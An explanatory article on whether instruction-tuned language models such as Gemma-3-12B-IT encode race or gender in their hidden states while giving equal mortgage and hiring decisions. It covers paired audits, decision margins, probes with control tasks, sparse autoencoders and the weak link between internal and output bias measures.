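# Protected attributes inside instruction-tuned language models that treat groups equally in their outputs

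## What is being compared: group information inside the model and decisions at its output

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, gender or age, on which decisions about people should not or legally may not depend. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, can screen job applicants and assess loans, and researchers test whether protected attributes influence the results. In these tests, some models give the same decisions to applicants who differ only in a cue to race or gender, but the intermediate numbers inside those models can still differ by group.

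Two mortgage applications list the same income ($90,000), loan amount ($300,000), credit score, county and ratio of loan to property value, but one applicant is called Greg and the other Jamal. The prompt tells the model to act as a mortgage underwriter and reply with a single letter, A to approve or B to deny. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave 1,500 pairs of this kind to Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model whose internals anyone can inspect. It approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Yet the gap between its average internal states for the two sets of names widened through most of the model, while staying near 1% of the size of the states.

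### From a name to a letter

Gemma 3 is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It first splits the application into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the vocabulary size as 262,000 entries. Each token becomes a vector, here a list of 3,840 numbers, and the vectors pass through 48 layers. At every token position, each layer uses an attention step to bring in information from other positions, then a feed-forward step to transform the position's vector.

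Neither step overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so the vector after layer l is a running sum:

h_l = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + … + (a_l + m_l)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector, and a_k and m_k are what attention and the feed-forward step add in layer k. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Below, a "hidden state" is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position.

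For a one-letter answer, the last position in the prompt matters most, because the model computes its next token from the vector there. Attention lets a position draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The name is near the top of the form, so it can affect the letter only if attention carries information about it to the last position, possibly through tokens in between. For this reason, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, treat the last token's state as a compact summary of the whole prompt. That description is fair late in the model, but in the middle layers some information about the name may still be at earlier positions, where later attention steps can retrieve it.

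After the last layer, two operations turn the vector into scores. The final normalisation divides the vector by its root mean square (square the entries, average them, take the square root) and multiplies each entry by a fixed learned weight. This removes the vector's overall size: if every number in h doubles, the result is practically the same. Then the model compares the normalised vector with a stored vector u_t for each token t in the vocabulary. The comparison is a dot product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, and its result is the token's score, or logit. The decision margin is the score for "approve" minus the score for "deny":

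M = (u_A − u_B) · norm(h)

In this formula, h is the hidden state at the last position after the last layer, norm is the final normalisation, and u_A and u_B are the stored vectors for the letters A and B. A positive M means approval. Tripathy and Buckmann block every token except the two letters, so the probability of approval is 1 / (1 + e^(−M)). This probability is 50% when M is 0 and about 88% when M is 2. M therefore shows changes in confidence too small to change the letter.

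Unequal hidden states are compatible with equal decisions because the margin M depends on norm(h) only through its component along one direction, u_A − u_B. In a space of 3,840 dimensions, two normalised states can differ along the 3,839 perpendicular directions without changing M. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) derives the effect of any change as the product of its size, the length of the readout vector, and the cosine of the angle between the change and that vector. A small change aligned with the readout vector can therefore alter the decision, while a large perpendicular change has no effect.

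A difference that is perpendicular to the readout direction before normalisation can still change the divisor, and so rescale the whole vector. Chlenski and colleagues measured this indirect effect in Qwen and Llama models by deleting sentences from reading-comprehension prompts, and found it small. The effect may not always be negligible, and it matters again in the worked example below.

This analysis applies only to the end of the model. A difference in layer 20 still passes through 28 more layers, which can turn it towards the readout direction, turn it away, or cancel it. The margin formula alone does not determine which of these happens.

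### Pretraining and instruction tuning

Developers train models like Gemma in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in its training data. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 trained on 12 trillion tokens using distillation, which means it learned to match another model's predictions. Pretraining produces a base model. Given a loan application, a base model continues the text in whatever way its training data makes likely, which may not be a considered answer.

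Instruction tuning trains the base model further so that it follows requests. Google DeepMind tuned Gemma 3 by distillation from a large instruction-tuned model, followed by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that score well on some measure more likely. The rewards covered helpfulness, mathematics, coding, reasoning, instruction-following, multilingual ability and reducing harmful output. None of these rewards is specific to credit decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann point out that Google's safety policies for the model cover bias and stereotyping, so training plausibly encouraged equal treatment in general, which would then have happened to carry over to mortgages.

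The base and tuned versions have the same layers and the same readout step, so their hidden states and margins can be compared. Tuning does not necessarily make decisions more equal. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (2026), a study of hiring decisions across 29 models and 177 occupations, found small demographic effects in pretrained models and much larger ones after instruction tuning, in favour of female and Black candidates and against disabled ones. Models with equal outputs are therefore only a subset of instruction-tuned models, and Gemma's behaviour on mortgages can't be assumed to be typical of instruction-tuned models in general.

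### Equal for whom?

Output parity, as the term is used here, means equal decision rates for groups whose decision-relevant features are the same. A paired audit tests for it by submitting each case twice and changing only the cue, such as a name. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), a test of résumé screening, expresses the gender gap in percentage points:

gap = [P(yes | male) − P(yes | female)] × 100

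Of the thirteen models in that test, ten favoured women, one favoured men, and two had gaps indistinguishable from zero (Gemini-2.5-flash at −0.03 points and GPT-5.4-mini at +0.11).

Output parity compares rates across groups, so the two members of a matched pair can still receive different decisions. If a model approves Greg and denies Jamal in ten pairs and does the opposite in ten others, the approval rates are equal even though the name apparently mattered in all twenty pairs.

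Demographic parity, unlike output parity, requires equal approval rates across whole populations of applicants, whatever their finances. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 applicants in one group have credit scores above 700, compared with 400 of 1,000 in another, and that a model approves exactly the applicants above 700. Swapping names changes no decision, so output parity holds. But the approval rates are 60% and 40%, so demographic parity fails. To bring both rates to 50%, the model would need a different cut-off for each group, and then two applicants with the same score could receive different decisions.

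The two standards give the same number in Tripathy and Buckmann's data because every financial profile appears once with each kind of name. Real applicant pools differ in income, credit history and place of residence, so the near-equal approval rates in the audit do not predict approval rates there. The design also holds the county fixed within each pair, so a model that marked down every applicant from a mostly Black county would still pass the name test.

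### Encoded, used, suppressed

Research on this topic often conflates three claims about the inside of a model. An attribute is *encoded* if someone can read it from the hidden states. It is *used* if it changes the output when the model runs normally. It is *suppressed* if some process in the model cancels or blocks an effect that the encoded attribute would otherwise have.

The usual test for encoding is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the attribute from hidden states. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of yes/no questions about cause and effect, uses a stricter test. It counts a hidden state as encoding an answer only if the readout recovers that answer, gives the opposite answer on a minimally changed version of the question, and does no better than chance when sham or random directions replace the original one. Even then, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses,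 probing measures whether information is available without showing whether the model uses it.

Showing that a model encodes a protected attribute is also a weaker claim than showing that it is biased. A model that can address a letter to Jamal must carry some information about the name, and names correlate with race, so a probe may well detect race in a model that has no tendency to associate any race with negative traits. Bouchouchi and colleagues measure something closer to bias by testing how strongly words such as "nurse" align with a gender direction in prompts that contain no gender cue. Such an alignment is an encoded stereotype, which is different from encoded group membership, though the phrase "biased internals" can refer to either.

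In other settings, models fairly often encode information that they do not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nested structure, and the bracket currently on top of the stack from the hidden states. Deleting the directions for depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking attention to the top bracket destroyed it.

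A model can also represent demographic information internally but barely use it in its outputs. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked Mistral-7B to predict how different American groups answer survey questions. In places, the model's internal arrangement of the groups resembled their real differences of opinion, with correlations up to 0.63, yet replacing the entire demographic identity in the prompt moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error. This was a base model with no instruction tuning, so the result shows that weak use of group information can occur without fairness training. It does not establish what happens in lending, because the task was predicting survey opinions, where using the group would have been legitimate.

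A made-up model with three numbers in its hidden state illustrates the distinction. The first number represents creditworthiness, the second the group, and the third everything else. A creditworthy applicant named Greg is represented as (1, 1, 1), and Jamal, who has the same finances, as (1, −1, 1). The root mean square of each vector is 1, so normalisation leaves both unchanged if the learned weights are also 1. If u_A − u_B is (2, 0, 0), both applicants have M = 2 and get an A. A probe that checks the sign of the second number identifies the group every time, so the attribute is encoded, but the model neither uses nor suppresses it.

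Deleting the marker from this model sets the second number to zero, which shrinks the divisor and raises the margin M to about 2.45 for both applicants. The margin changes even though the model makes no use of the group. A test of whether the model uses the group therefore has to measure the *gap* between the groups, since normalisation alone can shift both margins together.

We can now add two components in earlier layers. One subtracts 2 from creditworthiness whenever the marker is −1, and a later one adds the 2 back under the same condition. The final states are still (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), and the margins are unchanged, so neither a paired audit nor a probe on the final state can distinguish this model from the simpler one. But this model does suppress an effect, and whether an experiment reveals it can depend on where the experimenter intervenes. If the experimenter sets the marker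 to zero between the two components, the subtraction has already happened but the correction no longer fires. Jamal then ends at (−1, 0, 1) with a margin of about −2.45 and is denied, while Greg's margin is about +2.45. If the experimenter sets the marker to zero before both components, neither fires and no gap appears.

A model can also use group information and still give both applicants the same letter. If we drop the two extra components and change u_A − u_B to (2, 0.5, 0), Greg's margin becomes 2.5 and Jamal's 1.5. Both still get an A, but an applicant close to the threshold could win or lose a mortgage because of the name. An audit that records only letters will miss this unless it includes enough borderline cases, which is a good reason to record margins too.

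Tripathy and Buckmann conclude from Gemma's diverging hidden states that it encodes race, and from its equal approvals and margins that it does not use race in these decisions. They also claim that the model suppresses the influence of race. Equal outputs and unequal hidden states are not enough to show this, since the simplest three-number model has both. Evidence for suppression has to come from experiments that change the hidden states while the model runs.

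## Paired audits: what equal approval rates establish

The paired audit comes from labour economics. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious résumés to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago newspapers, and gave each résumé a White- or Black-sounding name at random. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks for interviews. Because the names were random, résumé quality could not explain the gap.

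Field experiments with résumés compare averages because an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. A language model has no memory of earlier prompts, so a researcher can submit the same application under both names and compare the answers directly. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, point out that a model run without random sampling is a fixed function of its input. If changing only the name changes the answer, the name caused the difference.

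### The mortgage audit

Tripathy and Buckmann used 15 White-associated and 15 Black-associated names, 20 credit-score bands, 15 bands of loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value) and ten US counties. Incomes ranged from $40,000 to $150,000 and loans from $200,000 to $1 million. The software blocks every answer except A and B, so Gemma-3-12B-IT cannot output a refusal, a hedged answer or a request for a payslip.

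Equal treatment would mean little if the model ignored applicants' finances. The base version of Gemma approves everyone, however poor their credit, so it would pass any name test. The tuned model does respond to credit, as its approval rate and average margin both rise steadily above a score of about 600.

The approval rates of 27.27% and 27.13% correspond to 409 and 407 approvals. Gemma approved both applicants in 397 pairs and denied both in 1,081. In the other 22 pairs, it approved only the applicant with the White name 12 times and only the applicant with the Black name 10 times.

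McNemar's test looks only at these discordant pairs. If the name has no systematic effect, each one is equally likely to favour either side, like a coin toss. Writing b and c for the two counts, the usual statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (2 − 1)² / 22 ≈ 0.05

which gives p = 0.83. A split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 would turn up 83% of the time by chance. That is not an 83% probability that the model is unbiased, and an interval for the gap is more useful. The gap is (b − c)/n, or 0.13 percentage points, and its standard error is

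√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n ≈ √22 / 1,500 ≈ 0.31 points

so the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to +0.7 points, where positive numbers favour White names. Two separate groups of 1,500 applicants would have given an interval of roughly ±3.2 points. Pairing does so much better because most of the variation in approvals comes from the finances, which the two applicants share.

With 22 discordant pairs, p would have fallen below 0.05 only if the split had reached 17 to 5, a gap of 0.8 points. The audit therefore rules out anything like the 2.12-point advantage for White names that *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found in GPT-3.5-turbo's hiring decisions. It could still have missed a gap like the 0.40-point advantage for Black names in Grok-4.1-fast, which took 24,024 pairs to detect in that study. If the true gap were 0.7 points against Black applicants, they would receive 700 fewer approvals in every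 100,000 applications with this mix of finances.

The mix matters, because a small push from the name changes the letter only for applicants near the threshold. Suppose that 150 of the 1,500 profiles are borderline. A gap of 0.7 points overall would then be a gap of 7 points among them. Tripathy and Buckmann look for differences of this sort with a regression that lets the effect of the name vary by credit band:

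Y = α + β·Black + Σ γ_k·Credit_k + Σ δ_k·(Black × Credit_k) + controls + error

Y is either the decision or the margin, Black is 1 for a Black-associated name and 0 otherwise, and Credit_k is 1 for applicants in band k. The controls are income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county. The sum β + δ_k is the difference in Y between Black and White names within band k. These differences were small and statistically insignificant for both outcomes. The approval estimates for single bands are probably imprecise because a band holds only about 75 pairs on average, so the margins are more informative.

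Equal approval rates could still hide effects that cancel out. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-oss-120b had a gap of only 0.16 points, yet changing the name changed its decision in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs, 1,382 in one direction and 1,421 in the other. Some of those changes may be noise, since hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even with sampling turned off. Cancellation could hide much less in Gemma's mortgage decisions, because changing the name changed only 1.5% of them. Even if race caused all 22 changes, few applicants in this set were affected. The small number of changed decisions is stronger evidence of equal treatment than the matching approval rates.

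### The same model under other questions

Tripathy and Buckmann also found parity in approvals and margins in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Other researchers got different results for the same Llama model. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, it favoured Black names by 3.01 points, the largest such gap among the fourteen models tested.

A second mortgage audit found a gap in the opposite direction. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) used real applications that US lenders had denied to build 8,373 pairs without names. The two applications in each pair differed only in the neighbourhood's minority population share and its income relative to the metropolitan area, and those incomes were within 10% of each other. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct denied the version from the minority neighbourhood more often in all 15 combinations of state and group, by 12 percentage points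 on average. In New York, it denied 54.7% of the versions from Hispanic neighbourhoods and 34.0% of their counterparts.

These results are compatible with the name audit, which holds the county fixed and never states a neighbourhood's racial make-up. The prompts lacked credit scores, which Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge may have led the models to put more weight on the neighbourhood. The prompts also used a chat format on which the Llama model was not tuned. Still, a lender who relied on the name audit alone would miss a 12-point gap.

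An audit's result depends as much on the output measured as on the cue. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 denied the two neighbourhood versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. Among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it cited the catch-all reason "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the White-neighbourhood versions. Cook and Kazinnik asked the same model about a Black or white man with a given credit score. At low scores, it proposed higher interest rates for the Black applicant but was more confident about approving him. Auditors would have reached opposite conclusions about which group the model favoured, depending on whether they measured approvals or interest rates.

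GPT-4o-mini shows a similar reversal on gender. It favoured women by 1.85 points when *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* asked about callbacks. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked it to estimate salaries for 2,484 matched résumés, and its estimates averaged $899 higher for the male versions. The male and female versions also differed in descriptive wording, such as "technical" against "understanding", which accounts for part of the gap. With the wording held constant, the name, title and pronouns still raised the male estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Keita and colleagues also cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic detail to hiring prompts produced gaps of up to 12 points.

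### Explicit and implicit tests

Explicit bias tests use direct questions about groups, or questions where a prejudiced answer would be easy to spot, while implicit tests measure associations indirectly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first confirmed that GPT-4 did well on explicit tests. It chose "not enough info" on 98% of the questions that lacked the information needed for an answer.

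They then gave the model a list of words and asked it to write one of two group labels beside each. The bias score adds the share of group a's words that are stereotypical of a to the share of group b's words that are stereotypical of b, and subtracts 1. It is 0 when there is no association and 1 when the sorting is perfectly stereotyped. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" beside all eight pleasant words and "black" beside all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1. Across eight models, 19 of 21 stereotypes appeared. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse, 2026) reports a newer indirect test, in which six locally run models filled a blank with one of two first names. These models also showed consistent preferences, including one for White names, though the preferences depended heavily on the sentence.

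Word associations need not affect decisions about people, so Bai and colleagues added a decision test. GPT-4 wrote profiles of a Black and a White candidate, then recommended one for a secretarial job and the other for an executive job. It tended to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job. Within GPT-4, stronger word associations went with more decisions of this kind. But the researchers put the word-association and decision tasks in a single prompt and designed them to match, so the first answer may have influenced the second.

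GPT-4 showed less bias when Bai and colleagues asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time. The mortgage audit uses the same format, so Gemma might look worse if it had to choose between Greg and Jamal. But evidence from newer models suggests that comparison alone is not enough to bring out a racial gap. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) had five current models rate, decide on and rank candidates in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of 36 planned demographic comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing. For hiring, the researchers could exclude a ranking penalty for Black names larger than 0.052 positions, but their lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to exclude a penalty of the size they were looking for.

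In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between two people in scenarios that included mortgages. Selection rates were nearly equal across ethnic groups, but women received 56.4% of the favourable outcomes. The candidate listed first received 57.2%.

These results plausibly differ from those of Bai and colleagues because the models received different information. Bai and colleagues' job-assignment task gave no qualifications that favoured either assignment, so stereotypes were one of the few things that could decide it. Rozado provided documents for each candidate, and the mortgage audit provides applicants' credit scores. The age of the models may also matter, since Bai and colleagues tested systems from 2023 and 2024.

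### When "cannot determine" counts as fair

Some benchmarks reward a model for declining to answer. In the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), an ambiguous question might describe two people and ask which of them did something wrong, without giving enough evidence to tell. "Unknown" is the correct answer. The benchmark measures the lean of the remaining answers and scales it down:

lean = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers other than "unknown") − 1

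score = (1 − accuracy) × lean

A model that answers "unknown" 95% of the time and picks the stereotyped option in 80% of its other answers has a lean of 0.6 but a score of only 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. A model with the same lean that never abstained would score 0.6.

*Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared base and tuned models on BBQ and on UnQover, a set of similar questions with no "unknown" option. For Gemma 3 12B, tuning turned more than half of the biased BBQ answers into "unknown", and the average score on ambiguous questions fell from 4.36 to 0.15 on a scale where 100 is fully stereotyped. On UnQover, stereotyped preferences reappeared in tuned models, most clearly in small ones such as Gemma 3 4B. Abstaining is right when the evidence is missing, as Jeong and colleagues accept, but we can infer little from it about what a model will do when it has to choose.

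Abstention cannot explain the equal approval rates in the mortgage audit, because Gemma could answer only A or B. That restriction also means the audit does not show whether Gemma would ask one applicant for more documents and not the other if it could.

### What a name conveys

Names may be a weak cue to race. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled a user's race through a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit label in requests for medical, salary and legal advice. They measured how much each cue changed the answers compared with a version with no cue. With names, the shifts for Black and White users were almost identical, with a correlation of about 0.99, compared with about 0.89 for explicit labels. Dialect and labels often produced racial gaps where names produced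 little or none, and for GPT-5.2's legal advice the direction of the gap depended on the cue.

Names also convey more than race. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for hiring, lending and triage, does not interpret its results for Hispanic names as effects of race, because such names may also suggest immigration status. *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (2026) shows that models process names differently depending on how their vocabularies represent those names, so even two names matched on demographics may not be equivalent inputs. Such differences could explain some of Gemma's 22 discordant pairs. Swapping one White name for another would show how many decisions change even when race stays the same.

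Parity in a name audit may therefore mean that the model does not connect the names with race, or that it does so without the connection affecting its decision. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind a full profile. The models named the intended group in at least 98.5% of answers for Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab profiles, but in only 8% for White profiles, where they mostly answered that they could not tell. Those profiles listed affiliations as well as names, so the check does not establish what a name alone conveys. Gemma's hidden states are open to inspection, so researchers can look there for a connection between names and race.

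## Measuring group information in the hidden layers

Tripathy and Buckmann looked for race in Gemma's hidden states by subtraction. For each of the 1,500 pairs, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt after every layer, and subtracted the state for the White name from the state for the Black name. The average of these differences at layer l is the difference vector:

μ_l = (1/N) · Σ_i (h_i,Black − h_i,White)

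N is the number of pairs. Anything in the states that depends on the applicants' finances alone cancels out.

The length of the difference vector, ‖μ_l‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The relative length divides it by the typical size of the states themselves:

ρ_l = ‖μ_l‖ / [½ · (‖h̄_Black‖ + ‖h̄_White‖)]

where h̄ is a group's average state. Cosine similarity ignores length and compares only the directions of two states:

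cos(h_B, h_W) = (h_B · h_W) / (‖h_B‖ · ‖h_W‖)

It is 1 when the states point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

### How much the difference grows

In Gemma, the length of the difference vector rises from about 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then drops sharply in the last. It starts near 0 because both prompts end in the same token, and attention has not yet brought in information about the name. Raw length also increases with depth in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

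Tripathy and Buckmann's relative measure suggests that this rise reflects overall growth in the hidden states, though they describe it as the model amplifying a demographic signal. The difference is about 1% of the size of a hidden state at layer 24, where they place the start of the growth, and still about 1% at layer 46, so the hidden states must have grown by roughly the same factor as the difference. If a whole state doubles in size, every difference within it doubles too, including differences that have nothing to do with race. The final normalisation then removes the overall size, so relative length is the better guide to how much the name could matter at the output.

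The cosine similarity of paired states stays close to 1 in every layer, which adds little to this. For two vectors of equal length, separated by a fraction r of that length,

cos = 1 − r²/2

so a difference of 1% gives a cosine of 0.99995, and even a difference of 10% gives 0.995. High cosines are also common between quite different prompts. When Robbani averaged Mistral-7B's states for 169 descriptions of survey respondents, the average was 95% as long as a typical single state. It would have been close to zero if the states had pointed in random directions.

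A difference of 1% could still be important, because much of a hidden state probably reflects what every prompt in the audit shares, such as the instruction to answer A or B, and this shared part cannot distinguish one applicant from another. Tripathy and Buckmann do not report the difference vector between applicants in neighbouring credit bands, which would be a useful comparison because the model is supposed to act on credit scores.

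### Is it race or just different names?

Any two lists of names will produce some difference vector. Suppose that each name pushes the hidden state a distance s in a random direction of its own, and that race plays no part. The averages for two separate lists of 15 names will then differ by about

s × √(2/15) ≈ 0.37s

and adding more prompts will not shrink this, because the limit is the number of names.

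Tripathy and Buckmann therefore repeated the measurement with pairs of names from the same racial group. The difference vector was much smaller in both raw and relative length. They conclude that variation among names cannot explain the gap between the racial groups. This comparison is their best evidence from measurement alone that the vector is related to race.

The strength of the evidence depends on how they assigned names to the two sides of each same-race pair, which they do not describe. If they drew both sides at random from the same list of 15, each name would appear about equally often on both sides. The average difference over 1,500 same-race pairs would then be only about 0.035s, while the expected difference between two separate lists would be about 0.37s, ten times as large, even in a model with no representation of race. A stricter test would keep seven of the White names on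 one side and the remaining eight on the other for every pair. Name variation alone would then produce a difference of about 0.52s, and a between-race difference well above that would be hard to explain unless the Black names shared some property.

That property might not be race, since the two lists may also differ in how common the names are or in the age and class they suggest.

Tripathy and Buckmann also note that the values in the hidden states have nearly the same distribution for both groups, and take this as evidence that the divergence does not come from how the model processes the name tokens. But a distribution does not show which entry holds which value. For example, the vectors (1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1) contain the same values but point in quite different directions.

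### Probes

A difference vector compares averages, while a probe tests whether individual cases can be told apart. The usual probe is a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each entry of the hidden state:

P(Black name | h) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

Suppose two groups' averages lie one unit apart along the direction w. If individual states vary by about 0.1 units along w, a probe will almost never be wrong, but if they vary by 5 units, it will do little better than guessing. Tripathy and Buckmann did not train a probe, so they report the average gap in Gemma but not how reliably someone could identify the racial group of a name from one applicant's hidden state.

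A probe can also be accurate without having found group information. The mortgage audit supplies 3,000 hidden states of 3,840 numbers each, and a linear classifier with more weights than examples can generally fit any set of labels, even random ones. Accuracy therefore has to be measured on examples that the probe did not see in training. If the same 30 names appear in both the training and test sets, the probe can still score well by memorising which 15 names have which label. Testing it on new names would show whether it has found something that Black-associated names have in common.

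Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task replaces the real labels with random ones, so that a probe can succeed only through its own capacity to memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the resulting measure as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

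For the mortgage audit, an experimenter could arbitrarily assign each name to a red or blue team and keep that assignment in every prompt. If a probe identified race with 96% accuracy and team with 94%, selectivity would be only 2 points, and most of the success on race could come from recognising individual names. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy in labelling parts of speech, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

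Another useful baseline is a classifier trained only on the words in the prompt. *Probing Implicit Bias Risk Framing in Language Models* tested whether models encode the difference between a demographic detail mentioned in passing and one framed as relevant to a decision. The score was the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so guessing would score 0.5. Probes on hidden states scored 0.93, and a classifier that used only which words appeared scored 0.82, so much of the information was available from vocabulary alone.

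Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, tested how well probes could detect two cues to a user's gender, writing style and name. They took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each one in two styles, one with more features that linguists associate with women, such as hedges and "we", and one that was more direct. They then added an instruction to sign off with a common man's or woman's name. Probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct identified the writing style with up to 98.8% accuracy but the gender of the name with at most 71.7%, falling to between 61% and 68% in most later layers.

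Writing style also changed the responses. The name had no statistically significant effect on any measure of length or complexity. This may not be a second case of a model encoding an attribute without using it, because the probes were run on Llama, while the output results appear to come from GPT-4, the paper's default model. The null result is also imprecise, since responses to email requests in the more hedged style averaged 193 words with a woman's name and 210 with a man's.

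Van Koevering and Field report no control task for their probes, and their cross-validation did not keep names separate between training and test folds, so the probe could have memorised names. They also averaged the hidden states over the whole prompt, which probably diluted a cue as short as a name. Both probes performed at chance at layer 0. This is odd for writing style, because the two styles use different words, and averaging the token vectors at that layer amounts to recording which words the prompt contains.

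### The search for a race feature

A probe needs labels chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks hidden states into components without being told what to look for. It is a small network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. In its basic form,

f = ReLU(W_enc · h + b_enc)

h ≈ W_dec · f + b_dec

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and training pushes most entries of f to zero. The hope is that each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept.

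Tripathy and Buckmann applied Google's ready-made autoencoders for Gemma, each with about 16,000 features, at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41. They regressed each feature's activation on the race associated with the applicant's name, controlling for the applicant's finances and county, and examined the features with the largest coefficients. None of these features had a meaning related to race.

They offer two explanations. Information about race may be spread across many features, so no single one stands out, or a dictionary of 16,000 features may be too small to include a race feature. Two other explanations seem plausible. An autoencoder reproduces hidden states only approximately, so a difference of 1% could be lost in the error. Or the difference vector may mostly reflect other properties of the names, in which case there would be no race feature to find. The failed search does not show which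 explanation is correct, and it is not evidence that Gemma contains no information about race.

### Comparing the model's groups with real ones

Robbani tested whether Mistral-7B arranges groups according to how their opinions differ, which is harder than telling the groups apart. The study covered 169 groups defined by two attributes each, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29. For every pair of groups, it measured how far apart their answers were in Pew Research Center surveys, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the amount of probability that has to move along the answer scale to turn one group's answers into the other's, multiplied by how far it moves.

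Robbani then gave the model prompts describing each group and measured the distance between two groups inside the model as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their hidden states. The final score was the Spearman correlation between the two sets of distances, which is 1 if the pairs of groups rank in the same order in both sets and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

Robbani read the residual stream after each layer and the output of each of the 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units within the attention steps. Picking the best of 1,024 heads would inflate the result, so Robbani chose a location using three wordings of the prompt and scored it on a fourth. The last column below is for one head in layer 11 throughout and excludes any correlation that the similarity of the label words could explain.

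| Groups defined by | Residual stream | Attention heads | One fixed head, controlling for word similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Education and income | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Religion and party | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Race and party | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Race and ideology | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Race and religion | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

Attention heads matched the surveys better than the residual stream, though only slightly for education and income. Robbani attributes this to the residual stream adding up the outputs of all the components, which dilutes a pattern carried by a few heads. Tripathy and Buckmann read only the residual stream, so they may have missed stronger group information in individual heads.

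Results for race were weak. The correlation for race and religion was the lowest in every column, and it was not quite significant after controlling for word similarity (p = 0.056). It also depended on phrasing, with the best head scoring 0.16 on one wording and 0.45 on another. These prompts stated race outright, so there is little reason to expect names to produce a clearer arrangement. A probe might still separate the racial groups perfectly, because groups can be easy to tell apart without being arranged by opinion.

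The same study shows how much a probe's success depends on the baseline. For groups defined by age and party, Mistral's own predictions were an average distance of 0.300 from the survey answers, and a probe reduced this to 0.211. But predicting the other groups' average answer to the same question reduced the distance to 0.133. The probe had mostly learned how people in general answer each question, and it recovered almost nothing about how the groups ranked on individual questions.

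### Do internal measures predict biased outputs?

Auditors would have more reason to inspect hidden states if internal measures of bias predicted biased behaviour, but early studies found that they often did not. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, 2020) tested whether, for example, male words lie closer to career words than to family words in a model's word vectors, and compared the scores with performance gaps between groups in systems built on those vectors. The two correlated positively only in very restricted settings, and in many cases they were uncorrelated or negatively correlated. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared internal and output measures across 19 newer models whose word vectors depend on context.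 The measures still did not necessarily correlate, even after corrections for mismatched measures and noisy test data.

One possible reason is that the two measurements often used different texts. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited an internal measure that had correlated strongly with output bias when both used the same dataset. The correlation vanished (r² = 0.025) when the researchers took the internal measurement on another dataset. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the comparison by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues with words taken from the output tests. Correlations were moderate to high for deciding whom a pronoun refers to, but there was little or no correlation for detecting hate speech. Mismatched materials therefore explain only part of the earlier failure.

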